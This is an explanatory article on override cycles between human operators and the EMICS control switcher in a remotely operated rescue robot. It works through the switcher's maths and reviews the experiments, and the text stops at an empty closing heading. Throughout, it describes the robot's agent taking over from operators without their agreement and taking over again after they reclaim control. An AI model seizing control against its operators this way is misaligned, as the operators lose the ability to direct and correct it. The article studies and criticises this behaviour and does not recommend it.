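# Conflict for control between a human operator and a robot's AI agent: how override cycles arise and how they are prevented

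## Robots that a person and an AI agent can both take over

Some remotely operated robots can be driven by either a human operator, who steers from a distance with a screen and a joystick, or an AI agent, the robot's own software, which can plan a route and follow it. When either can take over at any moment, the two can repeatedly take control from each other. Robotics researchers call this problem conflict for control.

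*Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) describes how a conflict for control can arise. Volunteers at the University of Birmingham drove a small wheeled robot through a corridor and offices in a mock search for disaster victims, watching through its camera from another room. In each office they had to stop in the middle and note a victim and a hazard sign. Sometimes an operator steered closer to the sign to read the lettering. The agent's goal was still the middle of the office, so it registered poor progress, took over and drove away from the sign. The operator then took control back because they had not finished.

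### Why the robot has two drivers

Robots go into collapsed buildings and damaged reactors because people cannot safely enter, so the operator knows the scene only through cameras and a map. Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues joined a five-day exercise of KHG, the German nuclear industry's emergency response organisation, as trainee operators (*Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*, 2022). In one mission they had to drive a robot with an arm up to a mock-up room, pull the door open with a wire loop, cross a steep ramp and put a battery-sized "radioactive" object into a shielded container. The mission took about 65 minutes on average, and two of the three trainees needed guidance from a colleague standing near the robot. In a warm-up task they worked in poor light, with a narrow field of view and delayed video. As the operators tired, they made more needless movements.

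The field report attributes most of the loss in performance to two demands on the operator's attention. Operators have to make out the scene through the cameras while moving the robot and its arm by hand. Better cameras and maps help operators see but don't reduce the manual work, so there is a case for software that can take over some of the driving.

Operators also have other work, such as telling a rescue team where the victims and hazards are, and nobody drives the robot while they do it. An agent that can take over unasked could keep the robot going when the radio link fails or the operator is incapacitated, since nobody can then hand over control. Chiou and colleagues give this as a reason to let the Birmingham agent take control by itself, although their experiments did not test it.

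Rescue robots still need a person because rubble is hard for a planner to deal with, and someone has to judge whether victims are alive and talk to those who are. Distrust of autonomy is another reason. After the Fukushima Daiichi accident in 2011, responders drove the robots entirely by hand even though the machines had some autonomous functions, and KHG's equipment had none at all at the time of the exercise. Newer systems rely more on the software but keep a person available to help. *MOSAIC* (2026), a framework for teams of different robots, has each robot work on its own wherever it can and drop to a lower level of autonomy when it needs human help.

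### Who drives, and who may switch

A level of autonomy (LOA) is the share of control that the software has at a given moment. Levels range from teleoperation, in which the operator drives the robot by hand from a distance, to full autonomy, in which the software does everything. The designer chooses how many levels lie between them. The MOSAIC framework has three levels of control: the operator can drive a robot directly, give it a single task such as moving to a chosen spot, or leave it to work through a mission's points of interest. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), which deals with ground robots in rough terrain, distinguishes four modes, from direct teleoperation to supervised autonomy.

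Most research on conflict for control uses two levels of autonomy. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) describes the usual pair. In teleoperation, the operator steers with a joystick. In autonomy, the operator clicks a place on the map, and the robot plans a path and drives there. The operator therefore still chooses the destination when the agent is driving, which matters when the operator changes their mind about where to go.

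Under human-initiative control, only the operator can change the robot's level of autonomy, by pressing a button. Under mixed-initiative control, the agent can change it too. The part of the agent that decides whether to do so is called the control switcher. The one used in the hazard-sign mission, EMICS (Expert-guided Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher), changes the level when the robot's progress falls too far behind what a route planner would expect. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) describes such a robot as essentially a peer of the operator, with equal authority.

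Equal authority here covers the switching. It does not mean that operator and agent steer at the same time, which is what happens in shared control. There the software blends the two sets of commands continuously. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the common formula as a weighted sum:

u = (1 − α) · u_operator + α · u_agent

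The weight α runs from 0, full control by the operator, to 1, full control by the agent. Suppose the operator commands a left turn at 20 degrees per second while the agent commands a right turn at the same rate, and α is 0.25. The robot then turns left at 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 20 = 10 degrees per second. This is not what either of them commanded, although neither has taken over from the other.

*Sharing but Not Caring* (2025), a user study of a simulated telepresence robot, compared switching control with sharing it. In the switching condition, the robot drove itself until the operator pressed a button and took over the steering. In the shared condition, the robot's controller drove throughout, and the operator changed its path by shifting a filter on the cost map the robot uses for planning. This blends control during planning, so the weighted sum is only one way to share. Some authors use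 "shared control" more loosely for any cooperation between a person and a robot's software, but "shared autonomy" is a better name for that wider family.

### Jiang and Arkin's definition of mixed initiative

The phrase "mixed initiative" goes back to a 1970 computer tutor that could hold a dialogue with students, and researchers first applied it to human-robot teams in 1997. By 2015 they were using it for quite different things, and Jiang and Arkin tried to settle its meaning in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*. They define it as a strategy for human-robot teams in which people and robots seize initiative from each other, or give it up, as the opportunity arises during a mission. An initiative is any element of the mission, from wheel motion to the choice of goals. It is mixed only when each member is "authorized to intervene and seize control of ...".

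That last condition excludes many systems that their designers called mixed-initiative. In one search-and-rescue system, the robot looked for victims while the operator navigated, and neither could take over the other's job. In several others, the operator could interrupt the robot at will, but not the reverse. Jiang and Arkin class all of these as "disjoint". By their standard, human-initiative control is not mixed, however often the operator hands the driving to the software. The condition also creates a risk, because an agent with the authority to take control from the operator can take it at the wrong moment.

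Their taxonomy sorts systems by what the two sides can take from each other, when they take it and how.

The *what* is the span of mixed initiative. Jiang and Arkin divide a mission into goal setting, planning and execution, list the phases that each side may control, and count the phases on both lists:

span = |I_human ∩ I_robot|

A span of 0 is rated disjoint, 1 slightly joint, 2 mostly joint and 3 significantly joint. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin rate EMICS as mostly joint because the operator and the agent can each take control of two things, the driving and the level of autonomy. This applies the scheme a little loosely, since the level of autonomy is not one of the three phases.

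Systems differ in how they decide when to take over. A reactive system responds to a direct trigger, such as an obstacle in front of a sensor. A deliberative system first evaluates information about the task, the surroundings and the operator, and a hybrid system does both. Reacting is fast, which helps just before a collision, but many good moments to step in can't be detected from a single sensor reading. EMICS counts as deliberative because it uses a progress measure and a small amount of context.

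The *how* is the way the team coordinates the transfer of control. Jiang and Arkin illustrate the danger of a poor hand-off with a medical case in Florida, where a muddled hand-off of a patient led surgeons to amputate the wrong leg. In explicit coordination, the team members manage the transfer openly, mostly by communicating. They warn before taking over, ask for information, follow a protocol or give feedback. In one design in the survey, the robot would state that it is taking control and the operator could veto it. In implicit coordination, each side anticipates the other and adjusts without communicating. For example, an operator who knows that the agent drives corridors well might ease off the joystick on entering a long one, and the agent might take over the driving because it has learned what easing off means. This works only if both accurately understand the task and each other's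 needs. Jiang and Arkin add adaptive coordination, for teams that switch between explicit and implicit coordination as conditions change, and a class with no coordination, in which one side takes control without telling the other. Most of the mixed-initiative systems they surveyed had no coordination, because their designers had worked on when to take over and given little thought to how to do it.

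### What counts as a conflict for control

*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022), a follow-up to the EMICS article, defines conflict for control as a cycle in which operator and agent keep overriding each other. In the shortest cycle, the agent takes over, the operator takes control back, and the agent takes over again. This requires both sides to have the authority to switch control, so it cannot happen under human-initiative control, where the agent cannot take over.

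Unlike an override cycle, a single takeover by the agent is often welcome. Suppose the operator has let go of the joystick to sketch a victim's position for the rescue team, and the robot stands idle in a corridor. The agent takes over and drives on, and the operator is glad to let it. Chiou and colleagues compare this with a robot stuck in a corner whose operator is backing it out. Progress towards the goal is equally poor in both cases, so a switcher based only on progress would take over in both. In the corner, it would interrupt the operator's manoeuvre, which might cause a collision and would give the operator a reason to take control back.

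A conflict arises when the operator and the agent each use their authority against the other, regardless of which has the better plan. An agent can correctly take over to avoid a wall and still face an operator who wants the joystick back. It can also take over by mistake and meet no resistance because the operator is looking elsewhere.

A disagreement also has to last before it counts as a conflict. If the planner's route passes to the left of a box while the operator drives to the right of it, and neither takes control from the other, the disagreement ends once the robot is past the box. *From Shared Control to Symbiosis* (Varga, Ianniello and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a conflict state in blended control by "sustained misalignment" between person and machine, which may lie in their goals, constraints, estimates of intent or commands. This definition is broader than the one for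 switched control, because blended commands can oppose each other for minutes without anyone taking over. In a switched system, the sign of a lasting conflict is repeated takeovers.

### Announced but not agreed

The sources disagree about which kind of hand-off produces the override cycle. The 2021 article by Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin classes EMICS as explicitly coordinated. The 2022 follow-up cites that article for the claim that conflict for control occurs in implicit hand-off coordination.

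Both labels make sense given what happens at a switch, which Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) describe in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, the preprint of the EMICS article. When the autonomy level changes, the operator hears the same alarm that signals engine failure in an aircraft, a synthetic voice names the new level, and a notice appears on the screen. Jiang and Arkin list this kind of feedback among their examples of explicit coordination, so the 2021 label follows their scheme.

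But the announcement comes at the same time as the switch, and the agent does not wait for an answer. The 2022 follow-up contrasts this with schemes in which the other side must consent or the two sides negotiate. EMICS takes control without prior agreement, which the follow-up calls "implicit". The preprint had already called the existing method "the current aggressive override" and suggested replacing it with a negotiation interface, through which an operator could refuse to hand over control in the middle of a manoeuvre.

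"Implicit" is still an awkward word for this switch of control, which is announced but not agreed to. Jiang and Arkin reserve the term for teammates who understand each other well enough to do without words, and that does not describe an agent that drives away from a hazard sign while its operator is reading it. The operator knows at once that the agent is driving, but can object only by pressing the button to take control back.

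## How an override cycle runs, step by step

EMICS, the control switcher in the Birmingham experiments, determines when to take over by comparing the robot's speed with the speed a route planner would choose. It keeps a running average of the difference and changes the level of autonomy when the average gets too large. This works well when the operator has left the robot unattended in a corridor, but it produces an override cycle when the operator has stopped on purpose. The timing of the cycle depends on a few numbers in the calculation.

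### Measuring progress against an ideal driver

The "expert" in the name EMICS is a reference for how well the robot would perform if nothing were going wrong. Chiou and colleagues note that a designer could build this reference from simulations or recorded demonstrations. For driving, they used a standard navigation planner, which runs in the background even while the operator is steering.

The planner needs a goal on the map, the robot's current position and a map of the building. It finds the shortest route with Dijkstra's algorithm. The dynamic window approach then picks a forward speed and a turning rate that the robot can reach in the next moment. EMICS uses only the forward speed, so it counts the robot as stationary when the operator turns it on the spot to look around.

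A simpler measure would compare the robot's heading with the direction of the goal, but it would ignore walls. A robot correctly following a corridor round a corner would then seem to be going the wrong way.

The planner's map shows the walls but not the obstacles that the sensors discover later, so the speed it recommends is an upper limit, the speed the robot could sustain in an empty building. In the mock search for victims, the experimenters narrowed the entrance to one office with a box that was not on the map. The planner still recommended a speed for a clear entrance, so the robot's progress looked poor as it squeezed past the box, whether the operator or the AI agent was driving.

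The raw error at update t is the difference between two speeds:

e_t = s_E − s_R

Here s_E is the speed the expert planner recommends and s_R is the robot's actual speed towards the goal. If the planner recommends 0.35 m/s and the robot moves at 0.30 m/s, the error is 0.05 m/s.

The robot's top speed is 0.4 m/s, but the error never exceeds 0.1 m/s because the robot's limited acceleration keeps each new speed command within 0.1 m/s of the current speed. If the robot is stopped, the planner can command at most 0.1 m/s, so the error is 0.1. If the robot is moving at 0.2 m/s and the planner's target is 0.4, the planner can command only 0.3 as the next step, so the error is again 0.1. The error can therefore be the same for a careful operator who drives slowly and an absent one whose robot is stopped.

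### Smoothing out brief lapses

A single bad reading is no reason to take over, since the robot may only have slowed for a corner. EMICS therefore works with a smoothed error, an exponential moving average of the raw readings:

E_t = a · e_t + (1 − a) · E_(t−1)

The smoothing factor a is 0.06. Each new reading makes up 6% of the average and the previous average makes up the other 94%, so the influence of any one reading halves after about 11 updates. Increasing a would make the switcher react faster but also make it more sensitive to noise.

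If the average starts at zero and the raw error then stays at a constant value e, the smoothed error after n updates is

E_n = e · (1 − 0.94^n)

If the error stays constant at e, the smoothed error approaches e but never passes it. With a takeover threshold of 0.07 m/s, an operator who lags the planner by a steady 0.06 m/s will therefore never trigger a takeover. If the robot is stopped, the smoothed error reaches 0.046 m/s after 10 updates and 0.069 m/s after 19, then triggers a takeover at the twentieth update, when it reaches 0.071 m/s.

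### Fitting the threshold to earlier operators

The values 0.06 and 0.07 come from the behaviour of 24 volunteers in an earlier experiment, who drove a simulated robot through a maze and back under human-initiative control. In the doctoral thesis *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation ...*, Chiou (2017) modelled the agent's switches on theirs, assuming that an operator watches the robot's progress for a while and switches when it has fallen far enough behind.

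To find the numbers, Chiou replayed each recorded trial through a simple switcher that acts whenever the smoothed error passes a threshold. A grid search tried different combinations of a and the threshold. For each combination, the replay gave a list of moments at which the switcher would have changed the level, and a cost function compared them with the moments at which the operator actually did:

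j = Σ |t̂_k − t_k| + c · p

The first term adds up the timing errors, where t̂ is the predicted time of a switch and t is the real time. The second term penalizes false alarms by multiplying c, the number of predicted switches that match no real one, by a fixed penalty, p. In the 2021 article, Chiou and colleagues count a prediction as a match if it falls within five seconds of a real switch. Suppose an operator switched at 60 and 140 seconds and the switcher predicted 62, 100 and 139. The timing errors are 2 and 1, and the prediction at 100 seconds matches nothing, so the total is 3 + p. The search kept the combination with the lowest total over all operators.

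The printed formula has no separate penalty for real switches that the switcher misses. A switcher that never acts would get a perfect score, so the calculation must have counted misses in some way that the formula does not show.

The recordings are a bigger problem, because a threshold fitted to all the switches in them partly reflects operators' habits. Chiou's own analysis found no link between how often operators switched and how quickly they finished, which suggests that many switches had little to do with poor progress. One volunteer switched 37 times in a single trial, against an average of about 10, and went back and forth at almost every corner, even where switching gained nothing.

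A replay also cannot show how an operator would respond to a takeover. When the switcher "takes over" in a recording, the robot moves exactly as it did in the original run, and the operator does not object. The cost function penalized switches made at the wrong time, but it could not penalize override cycles because none of these operators had ever had control taken from them.

### The threshold version fails

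The first working version applied the fitted numbers directly. It changed the level of autonomy whenever the smoothed error passed 0.07 m/s, regardless of who was driving. Chiou tried it in a pilot with a few participants but soon gave it up because it switched far too often. The thesis calls it "intrusive and impractical". The 2021 article leaves out the pilot and presents the threshold only as a step in the fitting.

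Chiou concluded that the switcher was oversensitive to drops in performance. The arithmetic supports this for stops, because twenty consecutive readings from a stationary robot are enough to trigger a takeover, whether the operator is reading a sign, studying the map or lining up the robot with a doorway. The threshold version had no information to distinguish these stops from neglect.

### The fuzzy version and its three rules

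The replacement, which became EMICS, uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong to a category to some degree between 0 and 1, and to neighbouring categories at once. The inputs are the smoothed error (small, medium or large) and the robot's speed (reverse, zero or forward). Chiou and colleagues based "large" on the fitted threshold and chose the boundaries of "small" and "medium" by judgement, so that the categories overlap.

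Three rules connect the inputs to a decision:

1. If the error is small or medium, do not change the level of autonomy.
2. If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, change it.
3. If the error is large and the robot is reversing, do not change it.

Each rule applies to the degree that its condition is met, and the rule that applies most strongly determines the outcome. The table shows how this works for a robot that is not reversing.

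| Smoothed error (m/s) | Small | Medium | Large | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no change |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | no change |
| 0.07 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 | no change |
| 0.075 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | change |
| 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 1 | change |

"Large" overtakes "medium" at about 0.0736 m/s. A stopped robot reaches that value after 22 updates instead of 20.

The fuzzy logic still outputs a plain yes or no, so for a robot that isn't reversing, it effectively just raises the switching threshold from 0.07 to 0.074. The designers expected it to make switching smoother and less intrusive, but this is a small change to a switcher that had just proved unusable. If EMICS was much less intrusive, the exception for reversing and the pause after each switch are likelier causes. The main experiments tested only the finished version, so they can't separate the effects of these changes.

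The exception for reversing covers an operator, or an agent, who is backing a stuck robot out of a corner. The robot counts as fully in reverse once it is moving backwards at 0.03 m/s or more. Reversing is the only context that EMICS takes into account, and the exception protects only part of the manoeuvre. The smoothed error keeps growing while the robot backs up. After 40 updates at the maximum error it is 0.092, well into "large", and only the third rule prevents a switch. When the operator stops to pull forward, the robot is no longer reversing, so the second rule applies and the agent can take over at the next update. The operator is therefore likely to lose control partway through the manoeuvre.

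### The pause, and switching in both directions

After every switch, whoever made it, EMICS resets the smoothed error and cannot switch again for a short time. Without the reset, the smoothed error would still be above the limit just after a takeover, and the next update could reverse the takeover. The pause lasts a couple of seconds according to the articles and 3.2 seconds according to Chiou.

The same rules apply whether the operator or the agent is driving. "Change" means a change to whichever level is not in use, so EMICS can also return control to the operator when the agent is doing badly. This is useful if the agent gets stuck at the box in the office entrance and the operator can steer past it. If the operator also makes little progress, the error builds up again and EMICS returns control to the agent. Control can then pass back and forth without the operator pressing the button.

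That looks like an override cycle in a log of switches, but the operator is not overriding anything. It happens because the design assumes that whoever receives control can fix the problem. The design also assumes that operators are willing to hand over control when EMICS takes it, and an override cycle begins when they are not.

### One cycle in numbers

Suppose an operator has been driving well by hand, with a smoothed error close to zero and no recent switch. The operator stops beside a hazard sign to read it and check the surroundings, which will take 20 seconds. The agent's goal is still the middle of the office.

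Two of the figures below are assumptions: the smoothed error updates ten times a second, and the operator needs one second to notice a takeover and press the button. The rest come from the published parameters and the 3.2-second pause, with the smoothed error starting from zero when the pause ends.

| Time | Event | Smoothed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The operator stops at the sign | 0 |
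| 1.0 s | The operator is reading | 0.046 |
| 2.0 s | The old threshold version would take over here | 0.071 |
| 2.2 s | The agent takes over and heads for the middle of the office | 0.074, then reset to 0 |
| 3.2 s | The operator takes control back, and a new pause begins | 0 |
| 6.4 s | The pause ends and the error starts to build | 0 |
| 8.6 s | The agent takes over again | 0.074, then reset to 0 |

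The sequence then repeats every 6.4 seconds. The operator takes one second to react, the pause lasts 3.2 seconds and the error takes 2.2 seconds to build up. The third takeover comes at 15.0 seconds. The fourth would come at 21.4 seconds, but the operator has finished by then. If the pause were exactly two seconds, the sequence would repeat every 5.2 seconds and the agent would take over four times during the same inspection.

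The build-up takes 22 updates, so its duration depends on the update rate. At five updates a second it lasts 4.4 seconds, and the agent takes control twice during the inspection. At twenty updates a second it lasts 1.1 seconds, and the agent takes control four times. If the average could grow during the pause, the agent would take control as soon as the pause ended, and the interval would shrink to 4.2 seconds. When the conflict persisted despite the pause, Chiou and colleagues concluded that it must play out over several seconds, and all these versions are consistent with that.

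A real inspection would probably go worse than the table suggests. In the second before the operator reacts, the robot can travel up to 40 centimetres. The operator then has to drive it back to the sign and find the lettering in the camera image again. The trace omits this extra time, which prolongs the inspection and allows further takeovers.

An operator who arrives already lagging the planner, with a smoothed error of 0.03, would lose control a little sooner, after 16 updates instead of 22. An operator who stops for only a second before driving on will never notice the problem. This may be why a switcher can work well in a task with few reasons to stop and badly in one where the operator wants to look at things.

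### What keeps the loop going

The cycle continues because the operator's override restores the conditions that led to the takeover. After the operator presses the button, the robot is still near the sign, the goal is still the middle of the office, and the smoothed error is back at zero, as it was when the operator first stopped. The agent therefore takes over again, and it will keep doing so for as long as the operator stays.

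When the operator presses the button, EMICS registers that the level of autonomy has changed but not why. The press doesn't move the goal, and no rule accounts for how often the operator has taken control back, so EMICS needs no more evidence to take over the tenth time than the first. A human co-driver who lost the wheel twice in ten seconds would probably ask what was wrong, but EMICS has no input for repeated objections.

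For the loop to repeat, the operator must also still have a reason to stop when the next takeover comes. The pause and the build-up after an override give the operator 5.4 seconds in the example. An operator who needs three more seconds at the sign will finish in time, ending the episode after one takeover, but one who needs ten will lose control again.

The loop can end when the operator finishes, or gives up and lets the agent drive. Setting a new goal beside the sign would also end it, because the planner's target would then be the robot's current position and the error would fall to zero. But operators set goals by clicking on the map, and one who is steering by hand has little reason to do that. Chiou and colleagues found that operators often departed from the goal they had given the agent.

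### Why a longer pause does not solve the problem

The simplest repair would be to make the agent wait longer after each switch. If B is the time the error needs to build up, P the length of the pause and r the operator's reaction time, the interval between takeovers is

T = r + P + B

If an inspection's length D is at least B, the number of takeovers is one plus the number of whole intervals that fit into D − B. The next table uses a reaction time of one second, a build-up of 2.2 seconds and the 20-second inspection. Its last column gives the delay before the agent helps an operator who takes manual control and is immediately called away.

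| Pause | Interval between takeovers | Takeovers in 20 s | Delay before a useful takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reset only) | 3.2 s | 6 | 2.2 s |
| 2 s | 5.2 s | 4 | 4.2 s |
| 3.2 s | 6.4 s | 3 | 5.4 s |
| 10 s | 13.2 s | 2 | 12.2 s |
| 15 s | 18.2 s | 1 | 17.2 s |

A longer pause spaces the takeovers out. With a pause of about 15 seconds, the second takeover would come after this inspection ends, so the cycle would not occur. The first takeover would still happen, because the pause starts only after a switch and no switch has happened yet. With the same pause, an operator who needs a minute at the sign would still lose control four times.

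Every second added to the pause also delays the takeovers that operators want. In the search mission, operators had to sketch the victim, the hazard and their route on a floor plan after leaving each search area. The three sketches took about 55 seconds per trial, or roughly 18 seconds each. Suppose the operator takes manual control to leave an office and is then asked for a sketch. With a 15-second pause, the robot would stand idle for 17 of the 18 seconds, and the agent would start driving just as the operator was ready to return. If the radio link failed right after a switch, the robot would wait just as long.

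The pause can separate short stops from long ones, but it fails here because stopping to read a sign can take about as long as stopping to draw a sketch, and only one of these stops calls for a takeover.

Changing the other parameters causes a similar problem. A smaller smoothing factor delays wanted and unwanted takeovers alike, and so does a higher threshold. At a threshold of 0.095 m/s, the agent would take over a stopped robot only after 49 updates, or 4.9 seconds. At 0.1 m/s, it would never help a stopped robot. No threshold separates the operator at the sign from the operator with the floor plan, because in both cases the robot is stopped and the error is exactly 0.1 m/s. To treat them differently, the switcher needs another input, such as where the operator is looking or where they want to go. Chiou and colleagues chose fuzzy rules partly because such inputs are easy to add.

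## The two experiments that exposed the conflict

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin tested EMICS twice, first in a simulated maze and then with a real robot in a university building. In the maze, operators finished sooner with EMICS than they had under human-initiative control. In the building they took slightly longer, and control switched far more often. Chiou and colleagues concluded that a conflict for control was the main reason. They had not set out to study conflicts and did not count them, so their evidence is the number of switches, the completion times and the operators' comments.

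### The simulated maze

The maze measured 11 by 13.5 metres and had only one route. Twenty-four volunteers had already driven a robot through it to supply the data for tuning EMICS. In that experiment, reported in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016), each volunteer made the round trip once in each of three modes: teleoperation, autonomy and human-initiative control.

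Each leg of the trip included one stretch that was hard for the software and another that was hard for the operator. On the stretch that was hard for the software, random noise in the laser readings made the robot worse at locating itself and avoiding obstacles. On the other, an experimenter put ten cards beside the operator, each showing two three-dimensional shapes, and the operator had to say whether the shapes were identical or mirror images. Operators were told to prioritize the cards over driving. A sensible team would therefore have the agent drive during the card task and the operator drive through the noise.

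Seven months later, 16 of these volunteers drove the maze again, once under mixed-initiative control with EMICS and once under robot-initiative control, in which only EMICS could change the level of autonomy. Chiou and colleagues compared these trials with the same people's earlier human-initiative trials.

Mixed initiative took 374 seconds on average, robot initiative 392 and human initiative 418, and all three differences were statistically significant. Operators also completed a set of cards in 34.5 seconds under mixed initiative, compared with 40 under human initiative, and rated their workload lower.

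The agent contributed surprisingly little to this result. Under mixed initiative, the level of autonomy changed 13.6 times per trial, but the agent made only 1.3 of those switches. It made none for 4 of the 16 operators. If the agent's switches alone had saved the 44 seconds, each would have needed to save about 34 seconds, roughly the time an operator needed for a whole set of cards.

The agent may also have helped without acting, because operators who trusted it could give the cards their full attention. One operator said that if the robot was neglected, "at least it will do something meaningful". But the operators had also had more practice by then.

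### A head start for mixed initiative

Every participant drove under human initiative in the first session and under mixed initiative in the second, so the human-initiative trial always came earlier, even though the experimenters varied the order of the two new modes. Participants had trained for the maze and driven it three times by the time they used EMICS. The standard deviation of their times had also fallen from 35 seconds to 15, as one would expect if the weaker drivers had caught up.

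Chiou and colleagues point out that learning when to switch cannot explain the gain under robot initiative, because operators could not switch in that mode. But the operators still drove by hand about half the time, so they could have improved by getting better at steering or remembering the maze.

*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* describes a later experiment that removed the head start. Ten people drove under human initiative and ten others under mixed initiative, for five trials each, in a different simulated maze. The first trial took 291 seconds under human initiative and 292 under mixed initiative, and the fifth took 280 and 282. EMICS gave no advantage in either trial. Both groups got about 10 seconds faster and could still improve, since an experienced experimenter needed only 272 or 273 seconds.

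According to that experiment, part of the earlier gain came from learning. Ten seconds is much less than 44, so practice may not explain all of the gain, although the mazes and the amount of previous experience differed. The later comparison is also weak evidence about how useful the agent's takeovers are. The agent took over only 1.3 times in the first trial and 0.6 times in the fifth, so the two groups were using the same system most of the time.

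### The search in a real building

To deal with the learning problem, each of the 12 volunteers in the second experiment drove under teleoperation, human initiative and mixed initiative, in an order that varied from person to person. Eight of them had taken part in the maze experiment, but this should not have favoured any mode, because everyone drove in all three.

The experiment was a mock search for disaster victims across about 100 square metres of the School of Computer Science in Birmingham. The robot visited three search areas in a fixed order and returned to its starting point. Soft toys represented the victims, a meerkat for a live one and a teddy bear for a dead one, and the experimenters moved the toys and the hazard signs between trials. The second task was to sketch a floor plan after each area.

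Three things made the driving harder:

- At the unmapped box in one office entrance, the robot slowed to a crawl or got stuck under autonomy.
- Shiny surfaces deflected the laser beams in some parts of the building. The experimenters had not planned this, but it happened regularly in the same places, so they kept it as part of the test.
- The WiFi was weak in one office, which delayed both the operator's commands and the video.

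Chiou and colleagues argue that the weak WiFi did not bias the comparison, because it affected every trial. But it may have had a larger effect under mixed initiative, where a delayed joystick command can leave the robot standing still and so prompt EMICS to take over. Under human initiative, the same lag only delays the operator briefly.

The table gives the average results per trial for both experiments. Workload is the score on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on which higher numbers mean more effort.

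| Experiment and control mode | Time (s) | Workload | All switches | Switches by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, human initiative | 418 | 43.6 | 10.4 | none |
| Maze, mixed initiative | 374 | 33.2 | 13.6 | 1.3 |
| Maze, robot initiative | 392 | 28.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Building, human initiative | 328 | 25.9 | 9.1 | none |
| Building, mixed initiative | 350 | 29.9 | 15.1 | 3.4 |
| Building, teleoperation | 366 | 38.9 | none | none |

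In the building, human initiative was significantly faster than teleoperation. Mixed initiative fell between them and did not differ significantly from either. Operators found teleoperation the most demanding of the three modes, and their workload ratings for the other two were too close to tell apart. Collisions were too rare to compare, with one under human initiative, one under mixed initiative and three under teleoperation across all 12 operators. The floor plans took about the same time and contained about the same number of errors in every mode.

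The 22-second gap between human and mixed initiative is borderline. The published statistics imply that a gap of about 21 seconds would be significant if the test pooled the scatter of all three modes, as the textbook version does. Chiou and colleagues report no significant difference, which is possible if their test used only the scatter of the two modes being compared. The experiment had only 12 participants, so EMICS may have slowed them down or made no difference, but there is no sign of the large gain seen in the maze.

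Many operators said they generally trusted EMICS because it had sometimes switched levels when that made sense. They also felt that it kept them from driving freely and was intrusive at times. Others thought it redundant because they could easily change the level themselves.

### Counting the extra switches

The number of switches rose from 9.1 per trial under human initiative to 15.1 under mixed initiative, a statistically significant increase and the clearest numerical sign of a conflict. Over all 12 operators, the total rose from 109 to 181. The agent made 41 of the 181 switches, so the operators made 140, 31 more than they had made without the agent.

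One might expect operators to press the button less often when the agent does some of the switching for them. Taking control back from the agent would explain why they pressed it more. If operators keep their usual habits and also reverse a share q of the agent's switches, then

extra switches = A · (1 + q)

where A is the number of switches the agent makes. With A at 3.4 and every switch reversed, this gives 6.8 extra switches per trial. The observed figure was 6.0, which corresponds to operators reversing about three quarters of the agent's switches. Designers have since used a similar quantity: in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the rule for transferring control depends partly on the operator's propensity to override.

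The match with the observed figure is suggestive, but a harmless takeover can produce the same two switches as a conflict. For example, the agent may take over the idle robot while the operator is marking the floor plan, and the operator may then press the button to resume driving by hand. The log would show a switch by the agent and a reversal by the operator, as it would after a conflict over a hazard sign. Each trial included three stops for the floor plan, and the agent made 3.4 switches, so in principle most of its switches could have been welcome.

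The calculation also assumes that operators would otherwise have switched as often as they did under human initiative. But some of the agent's switches probably replaced ones the operator was about to make, adding nothing to the total. If so, operators must have reversed more of the remaining switches, or changed their habits in some other way, for the total to rise by 6.0.

The maze results are a reason to take changed habits seriously. Switches rose by 3.2, from 10.4 to 13.6, while the agent made only 1.3. Even if operators had reversed all of those, the formula would give an increase of only 2.6. The observed increase was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Still, the formula fits about as well in an experiment where Chiou and colleagues saw no conflict as in the one where they did.

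They cite a further difference between the two experiments. In the maze, people who switched often under human initiative also switched often under mixed initiative, with a correlation of .85. In the building the correlation was .47 and not significant, as one would expect if conflicts had disturbed people's habits. But with only 12 operators, that figure is compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to about .8, so the two experiments may not differ in this respect.

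The article gives only the total number of switches, but their timing would be much better evidence. An operator who takes control back one second after the agent takes over is probably objecting, while one who does so after 20 seconds has probably just finished the floor plan. A robot-initiative trial in the building would also have helped, because operators could not have overridden the agent. If the agent had switched much less often in that trial than under mixed initiative, many of its mixed-initiative switches would probably have been repeats that followed an override. Chiou and colleagues propose a larger experiment with robot initiative, mixed initiative and human initiative, but without teleoperation.

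### Agent switches and slow trials

Under mixed initiative in the building, operators whose trials contained more agent switches took longer to finish. The correlation was .68 and statistically significant, though with so few people the true value could be anywhere from about .2 to .9.

Conflict for control could explain the 22-second gap between mixed and human initiative. Each unwanted takeover moves the robot away from what the operator is doing, and the operator has to notice, press the button and drive back. If the agent's 3.4 switches caused the whole gap, each would have added about six seconds, which is plausible for this kind of interruption.

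But slow driving could also have caused the switches. EMICS takes over when progress is poor, so it will intervene more often with a slow driver even if every intervention helps. A slow trial also leaves more time for switches. Chiou and colleagues mention that conflict may have slowed the operators down and that struggling operators may have needed more help, but they do not choose between these explanations.

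The total number of switches did not correlate with completion time. This is evidence against the first explanation, because a conflict adds reversals by the operator as well as switches by the agent. But the evidence is weak, since people differ so much in how often they habitually switch that a few extra reversals could easily go unnoticed in the total.

The experiment's data allow a better test, because each operator drove the same course in all three modes. If the operators with the most agent switches were also slow under teleoperation, they were probably just slow drivers, but if they were slow only under mixed initiative, the takeovers are the more likely cause. The article does not include this comparison.

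### Why the conflict appeared only outside the maze

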